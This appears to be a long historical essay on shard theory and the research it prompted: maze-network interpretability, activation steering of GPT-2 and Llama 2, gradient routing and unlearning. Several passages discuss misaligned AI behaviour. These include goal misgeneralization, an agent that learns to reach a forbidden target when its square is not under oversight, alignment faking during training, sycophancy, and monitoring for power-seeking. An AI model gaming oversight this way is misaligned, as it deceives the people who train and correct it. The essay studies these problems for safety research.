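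Kulveit's suspicion about credit has some support from a LessWrong discussion that predates shard theory. Richard Ngo seems to have argued there that the site's writers produced plausible ideas but rarely tested them or asked how they fitted into existing thought. He first said the standards were too low for solid progress, then softened this to calling them an important bottleneck. One defender replied that half-formed ideas have to come first. Another largely agreed with Ngo, regretted the decline of long literature reviews, and said Sotala had been rightly disappointed by the response to a post on what the science really says about fast and slow thinking. One case doesn't establish a general pattern, but it is the sort of outcome to expect if Kulveit's explanation is right.

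### The precedents readers named

Kulveit named fields rather than papers, so his review is hard to check directly. Other readers were more specific. GeneSmith, who had also raised heritability, quoted a description of the lamprey's brain from Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. Different regions of the brain specialize in different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region sends a bid to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, and the strength of the bid depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The striatum suppresses every behaviour by default and releases the one with the strongest bid. If a predator is near, the bid to flee is stronger than the bid to build a nest, so the lamprey flees.

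The lamprey's regions clearly resemble bidding shards. The main difference is that the regions compete over what the fish does now, while the juice shard also bids on plans about juice that is out of sight. The description also doesn't explain how a region comes to specialize, which is most of what shard theory is about. GeneSmith thought Pope and Turner might have independently rederived an established account of the brain, and that this made their theory more likely to be right. But they had drawn on Byrnes, who reads a great deal of neuroscience, so the agreement isn't fully independent. It also supports only the idea of bidding, which is the part of the theory they can least claim to have invented.

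A second reader thought both descriptions resembled hierarchical reinforcement learning, and cited a 1999 paper in which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined an *option* as a small policy with a set of situations in which it can start and a rule for when it stops. A robot might have an option for leaving a room that starts anywhere in the room and stops at the door. Like shards, options are learned, limited to certain contexts and improved by reward, but they also have an exact definition, which shards lack. An option normally has sole control while it runs, whereas several shards can influence one plan at the same time. Shard theory also gives a much fuller account than the option framework of which shards ordinary life will produce.

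Economists and psychologists have long discussed *constructed preferences*, the idea that people often work out what they want when asked, so the answer depends on how and when you ask. The September post's choice between $500 and $505 fits this idea as well as it fits shard theory. Shard theory adds an account of how past rewards determine what a person can construct a preference from, but the post didn't give one for that choice.

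Another reader compared shard theory to Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many parallel brain processes compete for a single conscious workspace. To this reader, Baars's "goal frames" seemed to overlap with shards that bid for dominance. But Baars's theory is mainly about how consciousness arises, while shard theory is about how a learner acquires its goals.

The reader who thought each memory might be a small world model cited a closer rival, Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy's proposal about how people choose between options such as an apple and a chocolate bar. In their proposal, people recall how each tasted, how they felt afterwards and perhaps a grandmother's apple pie. These memories sit in different networks and have to take turns using a limited number of channels, which explains why decisions take time. Shard theory has no comparable account of how long a choice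 should take. With one, measuring decision times would have been an easy way to distinguish it from other theories of the same behaviour.

None of these precedents contains the whole theory, but together they cover much of its account of how a mind works. They omit the claim that a trainer who understands how rewards produce values could use that knowledge to give an AI good values. Kulveit's charge of renaming old ideas therefore fits the theory's description of the mind as bidding parts better than it fits the research programme. His other criticism, that the new claims are confused, is harder to defend as a general verdict, because Chan found the same claims clear enough to list and to propose experiments on, even where he doubted them.

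### What the authors claimed as theirs

Turner later made a narrower claim to originality. He wrote that before his essay on reward, people mostly thought of reinforcement learning as a sieve, or as a carrot and stick, and tried to ensure that an AI could get the most reward only by behaving well. Few, he said, had suggested that what a policy does in new situations depends on why it took the actions that were rewarded. He gave himself and Pope credit for this.

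A commenter was puzzled because researchers had widely discussed policies that earn reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022, but agreed that shard theory had made careful thinking about reward more prominent and more exciting. The commenter is right that the danger was already known, since Hubinger and his co-authors had described it in 2019. Turner's better argument is that most of those researchers treated wrong reasons as a failure to prevent, while he and Pope wanted to use an agent's reasons to shape it. This is a difference of emphasis, but research programmes often begin that way.

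In this claim, as in his reply to Ngo about heuristics, Turner treats the study of how values develop as the original part of shard theory. In 2022, the theory had the least evidence in that area.

Some readers didn't care whether the ideas were new. One called the September post among the most important ever to appear on LessWrong, because it cast doubt on Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's reasons for expecting an AI to pursue a single goal everywhere. According to this reader, an AI trained in a narrow range of situations would more likely have several shards in tension and no clear direction outside that range. A respondent in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* later called the theory a useful lens but said that most of the conclusions people drew from it about alignment were wrong.

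### Ranks, karma and comments

The LessWrong Review gave a larger group a chance to judge. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, users published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 168 reached the final vote and 161 finished with a positive score. The main posts for and against shard theory finished as follows:

- 5th: "Reward is not the optimization target"
- 13th: "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems"
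- 44th: "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment"
- 49th: "The shard theory of human values"
- 117th: Soares's critique of the diamond plan
- 146th: "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome"

The two highest-ranked essays mostly argue against older views. The post that sets out the theory ranked much lower, having fallen from 15th in the preliminary vote. Kulveit's review may have contributed to the fall, but so may reviews of the other posts or a different mix of voters.

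A high rank doesn't mean that voters agreed with a post. Voters ranked Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" first, although Turner had collected passages from it as examples of what he rejected. They could give a post 1 point for good, 4 for important or 9 for extremely important, and someone can easily think both sides of an argument are important. Negative votes are hard to interpret too. A commenter on *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* explained that giving many posts a −1 is technically the best way to use one's points, and recalled that some people had said they did this.

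*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists 333 voters and 5,007 votes, or about 30 votes per eligible post. The 121 voters with at least 1,000 karma cast 56 percent of the votes. The ranking therefore shows what a few hundred committed users valued a year later, and it doesn't give the margins between posts.

Chan's summary and Miller's critique are missing from the ranking, but this isn't evidence that voters disliked them. Each needed a written review to reach the final vote, and the July 2024 listing for Pope and colleagues shows none for either, even though the summary had earned Chan $3,000.

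Karma and comments in the same listing need to be interpreted separately. Chan's summary had 138 karma and 30 comments, while Miller's critique had 80 karma and 59 comments. Miller's post drew more comments relative to its karma, as might be expected when a specialist tells a group that it has misunderstood his field. The counts don't measure which post was right or changed more minds. Comment counts also don't measure how many people took part, since Chan's 30 include a long argument about selection among a handful of people.

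The September post had 235 karma and 66 comments in July 2024. By late 2025 it had gained another 26 karma but only one more comment, so readers were still finding and upvoting it long after the discussion had ended. Its karma isn't directly comparable with that of Chan's or Miller's post because the moderators had curated it. Turner later wrote that he learned from the Review that more people appreciated the shard theory posts than he had realized at the time.

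## Experiments by the 2023 cohort

Team Shard's experiments in 2022 hadn't settled whether a trained network contains anything like shards, and votes and reviews of posts couldn't settle it. In early 2023, a new team under Turner, in the third MATS cohort, tried an approach that needed fewer resources. They examined the inside of a network that other researchers had already trained.

### A mouse trained to find cheese

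The network came from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper whose CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had also trained fifteen networks to move a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. During training, the cheese could appear only in the top-right square for the first network, anywhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares for the second, and so on. Team Shard mainly studied the fifth. It has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, and it receives a picture of the whole maze at every step.

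In training, heading for the top-right corner took the mouse to the cheese or close to it. When the cheese can appear anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training. A shard theorist would expect this behavior, since reward should have strengthened both tendencies.

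The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In many mazes, the path to the cheese branches off the path to the corner at what the team called the decision square. The team's statistics cover only mazes with a decision square.

### The questionnaire

At the start of March 2023, Turner published *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, which asked readers to predict the team's findings before seeing them. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and he promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. He asked what would make the mouse choose the cheese, and whether the network had a single objective, several goals active in different contexts, or something weirder. He also asked how many of the network's activations (the numbers it computes between the picture and the action) someone would have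 to edit by hand to send the mouse to a range of chosen places.

One respondent expected the mouse to go to the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares. The respondent had talked with the team and warned that this might have given some results away. They thought straight-line distance would matter, rather than distance through the maze, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image and so can easily learn a rule like "cheese nearby". They saw a 65 percent chance that the team would find two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner, and a 75 percent chance that the proposed editing would be impossible.

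Another respondent also expected a distance threshold, but gave a 99 percent probability to "something weirder" and only 7 percent to the editing being impossible. Both respondents thought the mouse was unlikely to have a single objective.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Turner also expected the mouse to be more strongly drawn to cheese that was close in a straight line, even if the path to it was no shorter, because seeing nearby cheese should activate a cheese shard more strongly. By standard reasoning about reinforcement learning, a trained agent should respond to the number of steps to a reward, because training usually discounts later rewards. With a discount of 1 percent per step, a cheese reward of 10 is worth about 8.2 from 20 steps away, whether the cheese is across the maze or just behind a wall. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance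 mattered after accounting for path length.

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023) describes a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Peli Grietzer, one of Turner's mentees, fitted it to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 more. Using four factors, the regression predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 83.3 percent accuracy, compared with 69.1 percent for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the path to it was short, when the cheese was close in a straight line, and above all when the cheese was near the top-right corner. The fourth factor had the opposite sign from the one the team expected, and the team said they were confused by it.

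The paper based on this work, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, appeared in October under the same title as the post. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,239 runs and kept only the three factors whose direction of effect stayed the same however they set up the regression. Their predictions were 82.4 percent accurate, against 71.4 percent for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

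Turner's prediction held, but the effect is modest. Removing straight-line distance lowers accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 percent. Removing path length lowers it by about the same amount, partly because the two distances are correlated and each can replace the other. Removing the cheese's distance from the corner lowers accuracy to 75.9 percent.

The effect of straight-line distance is also the least consistent of the three. The paper includes regressions for thirteen of the fifteen networks, each on about 550 mazes. Path length and distance from the corner had the expected effect in all thirteen, while straight-line distance had the expected effect in nine, no effect in three and the opposite effect in one. The authors were more cautious about it than about path length.

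### Which theory gets the credit

The result counts against one rival explanation, in which the agent assigns one fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner and discounts both by the number of steps. But the first respondent had used the network's architecture to predict that straight-line distance would matter, without mentioning shards. A network that processes a maze through small filters may respond to visual closeness simply because it is bad at working out routes. The common assumption that trained networks are collections of rough heuristics would also explain this.

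The March post says the team had "privately speculated" about the effect and would later publish a review of its predictions, but no such review is among the four posts in Turner's 2023 collection *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*. The questionnaire asked about straight-line distance before the results came out, so the hypothesis wasn't invented for the write-up. Readers still have to take the team's word for what each member expected.

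The team also acknowledged a mistake. It had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and had dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. It later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than that, since in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place. People who had predicted "something weirder" could claim to be at least partly right.

A reader who saw the statistics argued that these patterns appear only because the network is mediocre at finding cheese, and that slightly better training would produce a pure cheese-finder. The reader offered even odds that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its world, would get the cheese more than 90 percent of the time after the same training. Turner expected the patterns to survive many small changes to training. He was evidently also the one who replied that the Dreamer result wouldn't do much to support or weaken shard theory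 as applied to language models. That may be right, because a small maze agent is very different from a language model, but the same difference limits how much the team's own mouse experiments can support the theory.

### Hiding the cheese

The interventions were more striking than the statistics. Turner's first idea was to run the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. In the post's example of a network with only two activations, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without give a difference, or "cheese vector", of (1, 1). In the real network, the team computed the vector about halfway through, from 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. The team then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step of the run.

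Subtracting the vector at the starting square must make the network behave as if there were no cheese, because it leaves exactly the activations the network would have without cheese. The activations are different at every other square, so the subtraction isn't guaranteed to work there. Yet across 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements incoherent. Surprisingly, adding the vector had almost no effect.

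Grietzer suggested that the vector might hide the cheese at one location. If so, adding it would do little, because the network already detects the cheese, and the vector should also work in other mazes with the cheese in the same place. A vector from maze 0 did make the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795, where the cheese was in the same position, but it had no effect in maze 3. It still worked when the cheese was shifted by about two squares. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently than it did when the cheese was actually removed.

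Grietzer then found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team found ten more channels that tracked the cheese. To test what these channels did, the team replaced their activations with those from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 11 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40 percent when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore mostly carry information about the cheese's location, with some influence from other things.

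Setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. That is one of the layer's 32,768 activations, or 0.003 percent, while the smallest option on the questionnaire was 0.01 percent. The intervention worked best near the route from the bottom left to the top right and could not send the mouse to some places, so the sceptical first respondent was only partly wrong.

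Mini and colleagues measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a target. The score averaged 0.647 over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. If every correct step on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would walk it without a mistake about 1.3 percent of the time in the first case and 2.6 percent in the second, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which means the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the team didn't find.

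### A motive or a belief

The researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter asked why it wasn't simply the network's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change the belief rather than the motivation. The reply, evidently Turner's, was that any motivation must be built from operations that don't look like motivation individually. On this view, the motivation is the whole circuit that draws the mouse towards a target, and changing the target is one way of changing the motivation.

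That definition of a motive is reasonable, but the commenter's distinction matters for shard theory. Answering Roger's question about whether shards are real components would require weakening one shard without disturbing the others. The maze network seems to pass this test, because the mouse went competently to the corner after the team subtracted the cheese vector. But an agent with a single utility function that values both cheese and corners would do the same if it couldn't detect the cheese. A better test would leave the network able to detect the cheese but weaken its motivation to reach it.

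The team also made a vector for the top-right corner. It altered a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top-right square, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. The team guessed that the network tracks how much priority the corner has, which would be the closest the team came to finding a motive. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector together produced both effects, so the two influences can at least be changed together without breaking the policy.

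In September 2024 another LessWrong post, *Exploring shard-like behavior*, returned to a maze-solving network to test whether cheese affects the mouse's decisions only within a certain area around it, a direct test of the claim that shards depend on context. The post still called the mechanistic definition of a shard an open question. The maze work is decent evidence that a small network can have several influences on its decisions whose strength varies with the situation. It doesn't show that these influences bid against each other or would survive in an agent able to reflect on them.

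### From the maze to GPT-2

After finding the cheese vector, Turner thought that subtraction might also change a language model's values. The March post proposed taking the difference between prompts that invite nice and not-nice answers and adding the resulting "niceness vector" to a model. Early in the project, he had given a 60 percent chance to a strong version of this idea, that the technique could change a language model's values quickly without retraining. He lowered this to 35 percent on 4 March 2023, after a few other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65 percent five days later because of new results and related work he had found. When he later claimed credit for foresight in the comments, he mentioned the 60 percent estimate but not the drop to 35.

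The team published "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector" on LessWrong on 13 May 2023. GPT-2-XL is a language model with 48 layers, released by OpenAI in 2019. One of the post's examples works like this:

1. Run the model on the word "Love" and record the activations going into layer 6.
2. Do the same with "Hate".
3. Subtract the second set from the first to get the steering vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a coefficient, here 5.
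5. Give the model the prompt "I hate you because", add the multiplied vector to the activations going into layer 6 at the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

Suppose one of the activations is 0.8 for "Love" and 0.2 for "Hate". The method multiplies the difference, 0.6, by 5 and adds the result, 3, to that activation when the model processes the new prompt. Without the vector, the model continued the sentence with an insult. With it, the model gave the other person's beauty as the reason.

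Because one good sentence could be luck, the team also measured how well a steered model predicts existing text. Adding a vector for weddings improved the model's predictions of text about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other text. This suggests that moderate steering changes the topic without doing general damage. Stronger steering can be harmful, although some very large coefficients left the output readable. A technical comment on the work explained that each layer rescales its input before using it, so later words receive a version of the vector at normal size. At the positions where the vector was added, though, it is so large that the later layers' contributions have almost no effect on the prediction.

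In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) published the GPT-2 work as *Activation Addition*, with what the forum announcement called "a few systematic tests". One test compared running times with and without steering, using 100 repeated passes over batches of 32 short texts. The latest version, retitled *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, reports state-of-the-art results in turning negative text positive and in making text less toxic. These results show that the method can control tone. Subtracting deception from a sophisticated model would be a different achievement. When the authors imagined it in the March post, they answered "Probably not" before adding "But maybe."

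### Llama 2 and after

A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up other differences between them, such as length or grammar. The next version of the method, contrastive activation addition, averages the difference over many pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end with different answers, A or B, only one of which shows the behaviour of interest. *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions*, posted on LessWrong in January 2024, describes using the method on Meta's Llama 2 chat models to increase or reduce behaviours such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

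The discussion of the Llama 2 work turned to whether steering was better than finetuning (training the model further on examples). A supporter was excited that steering had reduced sycophancy beyond what Meta's finetuning had achieved. A participant called Ryan asked how anyone knew that finetuning couldn't have done as well, since Meta may not have been trying to remove sycophancy. He was right to ask, because improving an already finetuned model shows that steering is useful, but not that it beats finetuning aimed at the same goal.

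Someone in the thread then described an experiment that could settle the disagreement. It would use the same set of prompt pairs to compute a vector for layer 15 and to finetune that layer with the rest of the model frozen, then compare the results.

Later comparisons have mostly been unfavourable to steering, and a developer who only wants to change a model's behaviour will usually do better to prompt or finetune it. In early 2025 Turner and his colleagues reported that their steering vectors had raised the scores of one version of Google's Gemini on a test of truthfulness. On the next version, ordinary prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project. The same year AxBench, a benchmark run on two small Gemma models, found that prompting steered them better than any other method tested, with finetuning second.

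Steering has held up better as a research tool, because it can change what happens inside a model without changing the prompt. In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic extracted "persona vectors" for traits such as sycophancy and used them to monitor and counteract unwanted personality changes during training. The team's recruitment page, MATS's *Team Shard*, says that steering vectors have become "a small research subfield". The page is advertising, but this modest claim seems accurate. The newer projects on the page, such as gradient routing, mostly change how a model is trained.

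### What the theory contributed

The recruitment page also claims that shard theory helped "unlock" steering vectors. This is historically plausible, since the cheese vector was the first thing Turner tried in a project meant to clarify what a shard is.

The method came from work outside shard theory. The March post credits research on a "truth vector" in language models as the inspiration, and cites earlier work by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who had already used steering vectors to change the style of sentences. The question "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory" appears in the post's account of how the team worked. Shard theory did encourage the team to expect motives that could be edited one at a time, which probably made them more likely to look for such motives. But the love vector's success requires only that the model represents the difference between love and hate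 as a fairly consistent direction in its activations, which is compatible with shard theory being false.

The paper on the maze uses the term "context-dependent goals" instead of the post's "shards" and "subshards", and it cites none of the shard theory posts. This probably made it easier for machine learning researchers to read. It also means that the results can't easily build support for the theory outside LessWrong, because someone who read only the paper wouldn't know that the theory had predicted anything.

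### Who worked on the papers

The March post names Turner, Ulisse Mini and Grietzer as the core MATS team. Mini mapped the mouse's behaviour and built a maze editor, Grietzer did the statistics and found channel 55, and Turner proposed the project and the main interventions. Monte MacDiarmid and David Udell, then independent researchers, helped with code and writing. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek joined for the paper, and Sharma drafted most of it. According to the paper's announcement, Lisa Thiergart helped handle the funding and set up the project.

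Thiergart was in the same MATS cohort, according to Turner's page about the team, and became second author of the GPT-2 paper. Udell, Mini and MacDiarmid were authors of both the post and the paper. Gavin Leech of the University of Bristol joined for the paper and says on his site that he spent 190 hours on it. A later version added Juan Vazquez of Arb Research as an author. Nina Rimsky was lead author on the Llama 2 work, and her co-authors included Turner and Hubinger, who had criticized part of Turner's essay on reward. The cohort provided the core of the maze and GPT-2 teams, but the papers also needed people who joined later, not all of whom can have been in Berkeley.

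Readers' influence on the papers is harder to find. They supplied predictions, objections and a valuable distinction between motive and belief. The October paper has an appendix arguing that the cheese vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at a particular location. This fits the commenter's view, but Grietzer had already suggested it in the March post. The paper also dropped the puzzling fourth factor, giving its own statistical reason. Its acknowledgements thank ten people for feedback and conversations, including Pope, Chan and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, but the March post had thanked the same ten before any reader could comment on it.

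## Later cohorts and the authors' retreat from forum debate

The 2023 maze paper no longer used the word "shard". By the end of that year, Turner had also lost interest in defending the theory on LessWrong, where he had published it. Explaining why in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, an open feedback thread from late 2023, he wrote that he mostly felt bad about the site and slightly dreaded logging on.

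His main complaint was that nothing he could say seemed to count. He thought many standard ideas about AI risk made no predictions that could be tested before an AI takeover began, and that their proponents rarely bet on anything. He and Soares had tried and failed to agree on a bet. If he refuted one philosophical argument, he expected its defenders to produce another. People also kept telling him that everyone already knew reward wasn't the optimization target.

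Some participants replied that the risk was serious because AI might well look fine until disaster struck, and one offered to look for bets. Turner evidently answered that a theory compatible with anything before the disaster should lose credibility relative to one that makes sharp predictions about that period. If one theory gives an observed result a probability of 90 percent and another gives it 50 percent, the result should shift the odds between them by a factor of 1.8 in favor of the first. The argument is correct, but shard theory had itself struggled to make such predictions in 2022.

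### The unanswered objections

A critic then asked why Turner spent so much effort on Yudkowsky and MIRI when other people also had concerns, including the critic's own about AIs based on shard theory, many of which shard theorists hadn't addressed. Turner replied that many of the claims he disagreed with came from MIRI's circle, and that people he knew still believed them. Though he was withdrawing from forum debate, he still debated friends at MIRI fairly often.

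He also explained why he hadn't answered the critic in detail. He saw little value in more theoretical research, "even in shard theory", though he thought it better than other kinds of theory. He had become less hopeful about debate on LessWrong and preferred reading papers and doing empirical work at Google DeepMind, where he now worked. He had felt worn out by arguing about theory on the site "since last December", apparently meaning December 2022, when he and Chan had their long dispute about selection.

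The critic wasn't satisfied, and replied that empirical work can become obsolete when designs change. For example, one type of image generator had recently replaced another, which probably made much of the work on controlling the older type useless. The critic argued that concentrating on experiments makes sense only if you have already chosen a good direction, and asked whether people should worry that shard theorists hadn't engaged with basic objections to their approach.

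This charge is too harsh in general, because Turner had answered Soares, Chan, Miller and many others at length. It is fair about reflection, because he had never worked out the bargaining process his diamond story depended on. The worry about obsolescence also had some basis, as the team's steering work on Gemini later showed. But Pope had already mentioned a counterexample. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, an open AI research group, had taken a method for finding a "truth" direction inside modern language models and applied it to an older type of network, where it worked without special adaptation.

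### Documents, threads and rooms

In the same feedback thread, Turner complained that comments rarely change important beliefs. Another researcher, who had recently been debating with him whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, thought this was unavoidable. Both had spent years on the subject, so a few short comments were unlikely to change either's mind. The researcher thought private conversation in person was the only good medium for such disagreements.

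About a year later, Turner rejected this explanation and gave three examples from his own experience. In early 2022, Pope's arguments overturned his whole view of alignment within two weeks, mostly through comment threads in Google Docs. In mid-2022, he was reading a paper that said agents are trained to maximize reward, asked himself what evidence there was for this, and could think of almost none. It took him about ten minutes to realize that reward is not the optimization target. In early 2023, a basic reinforcement learning result seemed to contradict shard theory's prediction. He went for a walk and considered whether the whole theory was wrong, then found that he had plotted the data incorrectly and that the prediction had held.

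The first example is important evidence about where the theory came from. Much of the decisive exchange behind what Turner's 2022 essay calls "conversations" with Pope took place in writing, outside any public forum or research cohort. The example also suggests that people can change their minds quickly in writing when they know each other and have no audience. Turner thought LessWrong made this harder because it draws attention to who agrees with whom, and because people in comment sections work hard to avoid looking wrong. Järviniemi's retracted review, which he later attributed partly to conformity, fits this view.

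The other examples are weaker. Nobody else took part in the ten-minute realization, so it is little evidence about debate. In the third, Turner kept his original view after finding an error in a plot that had counted against it. Researchers check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, and he doesn't say whether he would have checked the plot if it had supported his view. Comments under the reward essay had also persuaded him to correct it in November 2022, which is a counterexample to his complaint.

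One participant in the feedback thread gave a different reason to keep posting. This person wrote that many LessWrong users who were less vocal and less committed to either side were reading the arguments and changing their minds in large or small ways. If so, the reactions of Turner's opponents were a poor measure of what his posts achieved, although silent readers leave little evidence of what persuaded them.

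### Pope's view of the community

On AXRP in June 2023, Pope defined the research community broadly, including anyone who thinks that the brain learns during life in roughly the way deep learning systems do and that human values are a useful guide to aligning AI. This definition included Byrnes, who doesn't call his own work shard theory. Pope said the people who did use the name were primarily himself and Turner.

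He directed listeners to his and Turner's LessWrong profiles, the shard theory Discord, and a channel on EleutherAI's Discord where Belrose did her research. People far from Berkeley could follow all of these, but most projects were now on a private Slack, so it was easier for them to discuss the theory than to join the research.

Pope's own project, with two MATS scholars and an independent researcher, aimed to detect unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. The team planned to put a model through many conversations before and after further training, group the conversations by the ideas in them, and compare the groups. For example, if 80 percent of the conversations expressing a fondness for geese came from the retrained model, training had probably made the model fonder of geese, a change nobody would have thought to test for. Pope wanted another model to read such comparisons and flag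 important changes, such as more attempts to gain power.

Filan found this puzzling because he would have expected shard theorists to work out how to train an AI through something like a human childhood. Pope agreed that his work was different, but said current methods were already close to what shard theory recommends. Those methods train a model mainly by prediction and then add some reinforcement learning, as he thought the brain does. Experiments on the training process would also need more computing power than his group had.

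Pope thought some features of the brain were bad models for AI. A person can think privately about moral philosophy and adopt a completely different morality without any outward sign. He preferred GPT-4, whose parameters change only when its developers train it on inputs and outputs they can inspect. He was thus acknowledging that human reflection can be dangerous, as critics of the diamond plan had argued. Earlier in the interview, however, he had recommended copying the process that forms human values.

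According to Pope, a researcher who accepts that deep learning can produce aligned AI is in much the same position as other researchers who work on existing systems. He thought shard theory should still make them worry less about some dangers, particularly a trained model that secretly pursues its own goal while pretending to share the training objective. But if the theory mostly supports current practice, a new cohort can draw few experiments from it that only a shard theorist would think of. That helps explain why the group's later work could succeed with so little discussion of shards.

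Pope seems to have withdrawn from the forum more completely than Turner. Someone in *sunwillrise's Shortform*, a later LessWrong thread, listed well-known writers who had become less active on the site, and thought that Turner spent most of his time elsewhere and Pope spent all of his. Turner returned to public argument with his December 2025 essay on reward hacking.

### Choosing where a network learns

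Roger had asked, about shards, whether trained networks really contain separable parts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), from Team Shard's summer 2024 cohort, showed how to train a network to have such parts.

Ordinary training can adjust any part of a network that contributed to an error. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments without changing the network's calculations, and the trainer chooses which ones to block for each kind of example. Suppose a layer has two groups of units, A and B, and the trainer lets text about viruses change only the connections into A. If A ends up holding most of the network's knowledge about viruses, the trainer can delete A.

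In one experiment, the team trained a language model and assigned a single word, "California", to one of the many numbers that pass between its layers. That number also became associated with words the team hadn't assigned, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Raising it made the model write about California. Cloud and colleagues call this spread *absorption*. They suggest that once one part of the network can handle an idea, it reduces the errors on related text, so training does less to build the same ability elsewhere. Turner reasoned similarly in 2022 when he argued that habits learned early might leave a reward motive with little to improve on. Absorption makes that argument more plausible for knowledge, but the experiment didn't involve motives.

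In a larger test, the team tried to remove knowledge about viruses from a model with 700 million parameters. They assigned 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", to particular units and later deleted those units. At first the deletion damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text about as much as its predictions of the biology text. The team then repaired the model with a little ordinary training, retrained it on two examples of the biology text, and measured the remaining damage. The removal was selective but far from complete, with the model's error still 0.182 higher on the biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. On average, the model gave the correct next word about 17 percent less probability than before on the biology text and 3 percent less on ordinary text.

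The experiment closest to shard theory used a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The team wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the trainers could tell whether it had reached the diamond or the ghost only when that square was under oversight. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. An ordinary training scheme gave a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching the diamond or a ghost that was not under oversight. The agent learned to avoid the ghost when it was under oversight and to go to it when it was nearby and not under oversight.

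This result gives some support to the warning by a reader of Turner's diamond plan that a robot could learn to exploit simple patterns in its trainers' mistakes. The agent here learned to do so when trained with one of the policy gradient methods that Turner's reward essay covers. But the conditions were unusually favourable to exploitation. Mistakes were common, and the agent could see a signal that showed exactly when they would happen, whereas Turner had expected occasional mistaken rewards.

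The routed version of the network had two modules. When the agent reached a square under oversight, the update changed only the module for that kind of square. After training, the team steered the agent by using only the diamond module. With 5 percent oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

If a shard is a part of a network that researchers can weaken while leaving the rest competent, this agent comes closer to having shards than the cheese-seeking mouse did. But the trainers built the division into the network, so the agent isn't evidence that ordinary training creates one. The paper cites the team's work on steering vectors but doesn't mention shard theory in its main text or references.

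Cloud and colleagues point out that the method is sensitive to choices such as which words to assign and where. They also note that the grid is a very simple world, so deleting a module from a more complicated agent might leave it incoherent.

### Same behaviour, different insides

The next cohort's best-known paper, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), was also about removing abilities. In it, Lee, Foote and colleagues investigated why a language model trained to stop displaying dangerous knowledge usually starts displaying it again after a little further training.

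They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, even on Korean text. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random values and was trained only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

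The practical recipe follows from this. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability in a model by an ordinary method, then trains a fresh model to imitate it. The fresh model copies the behaviour but not the hidden ability. This is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make cheaper models. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model instead of starting again:

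damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise

Here α controls how much of the old model to erase and β controls the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 2.0 combined with noise of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.03, or 0.83. The damaged model then learns to imitate the suppressed one. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. Those results came from synthetic tests in language and arithmetic, but the method also made unlearning more robust on a more realistic benchmark of weapons-related knowledge.

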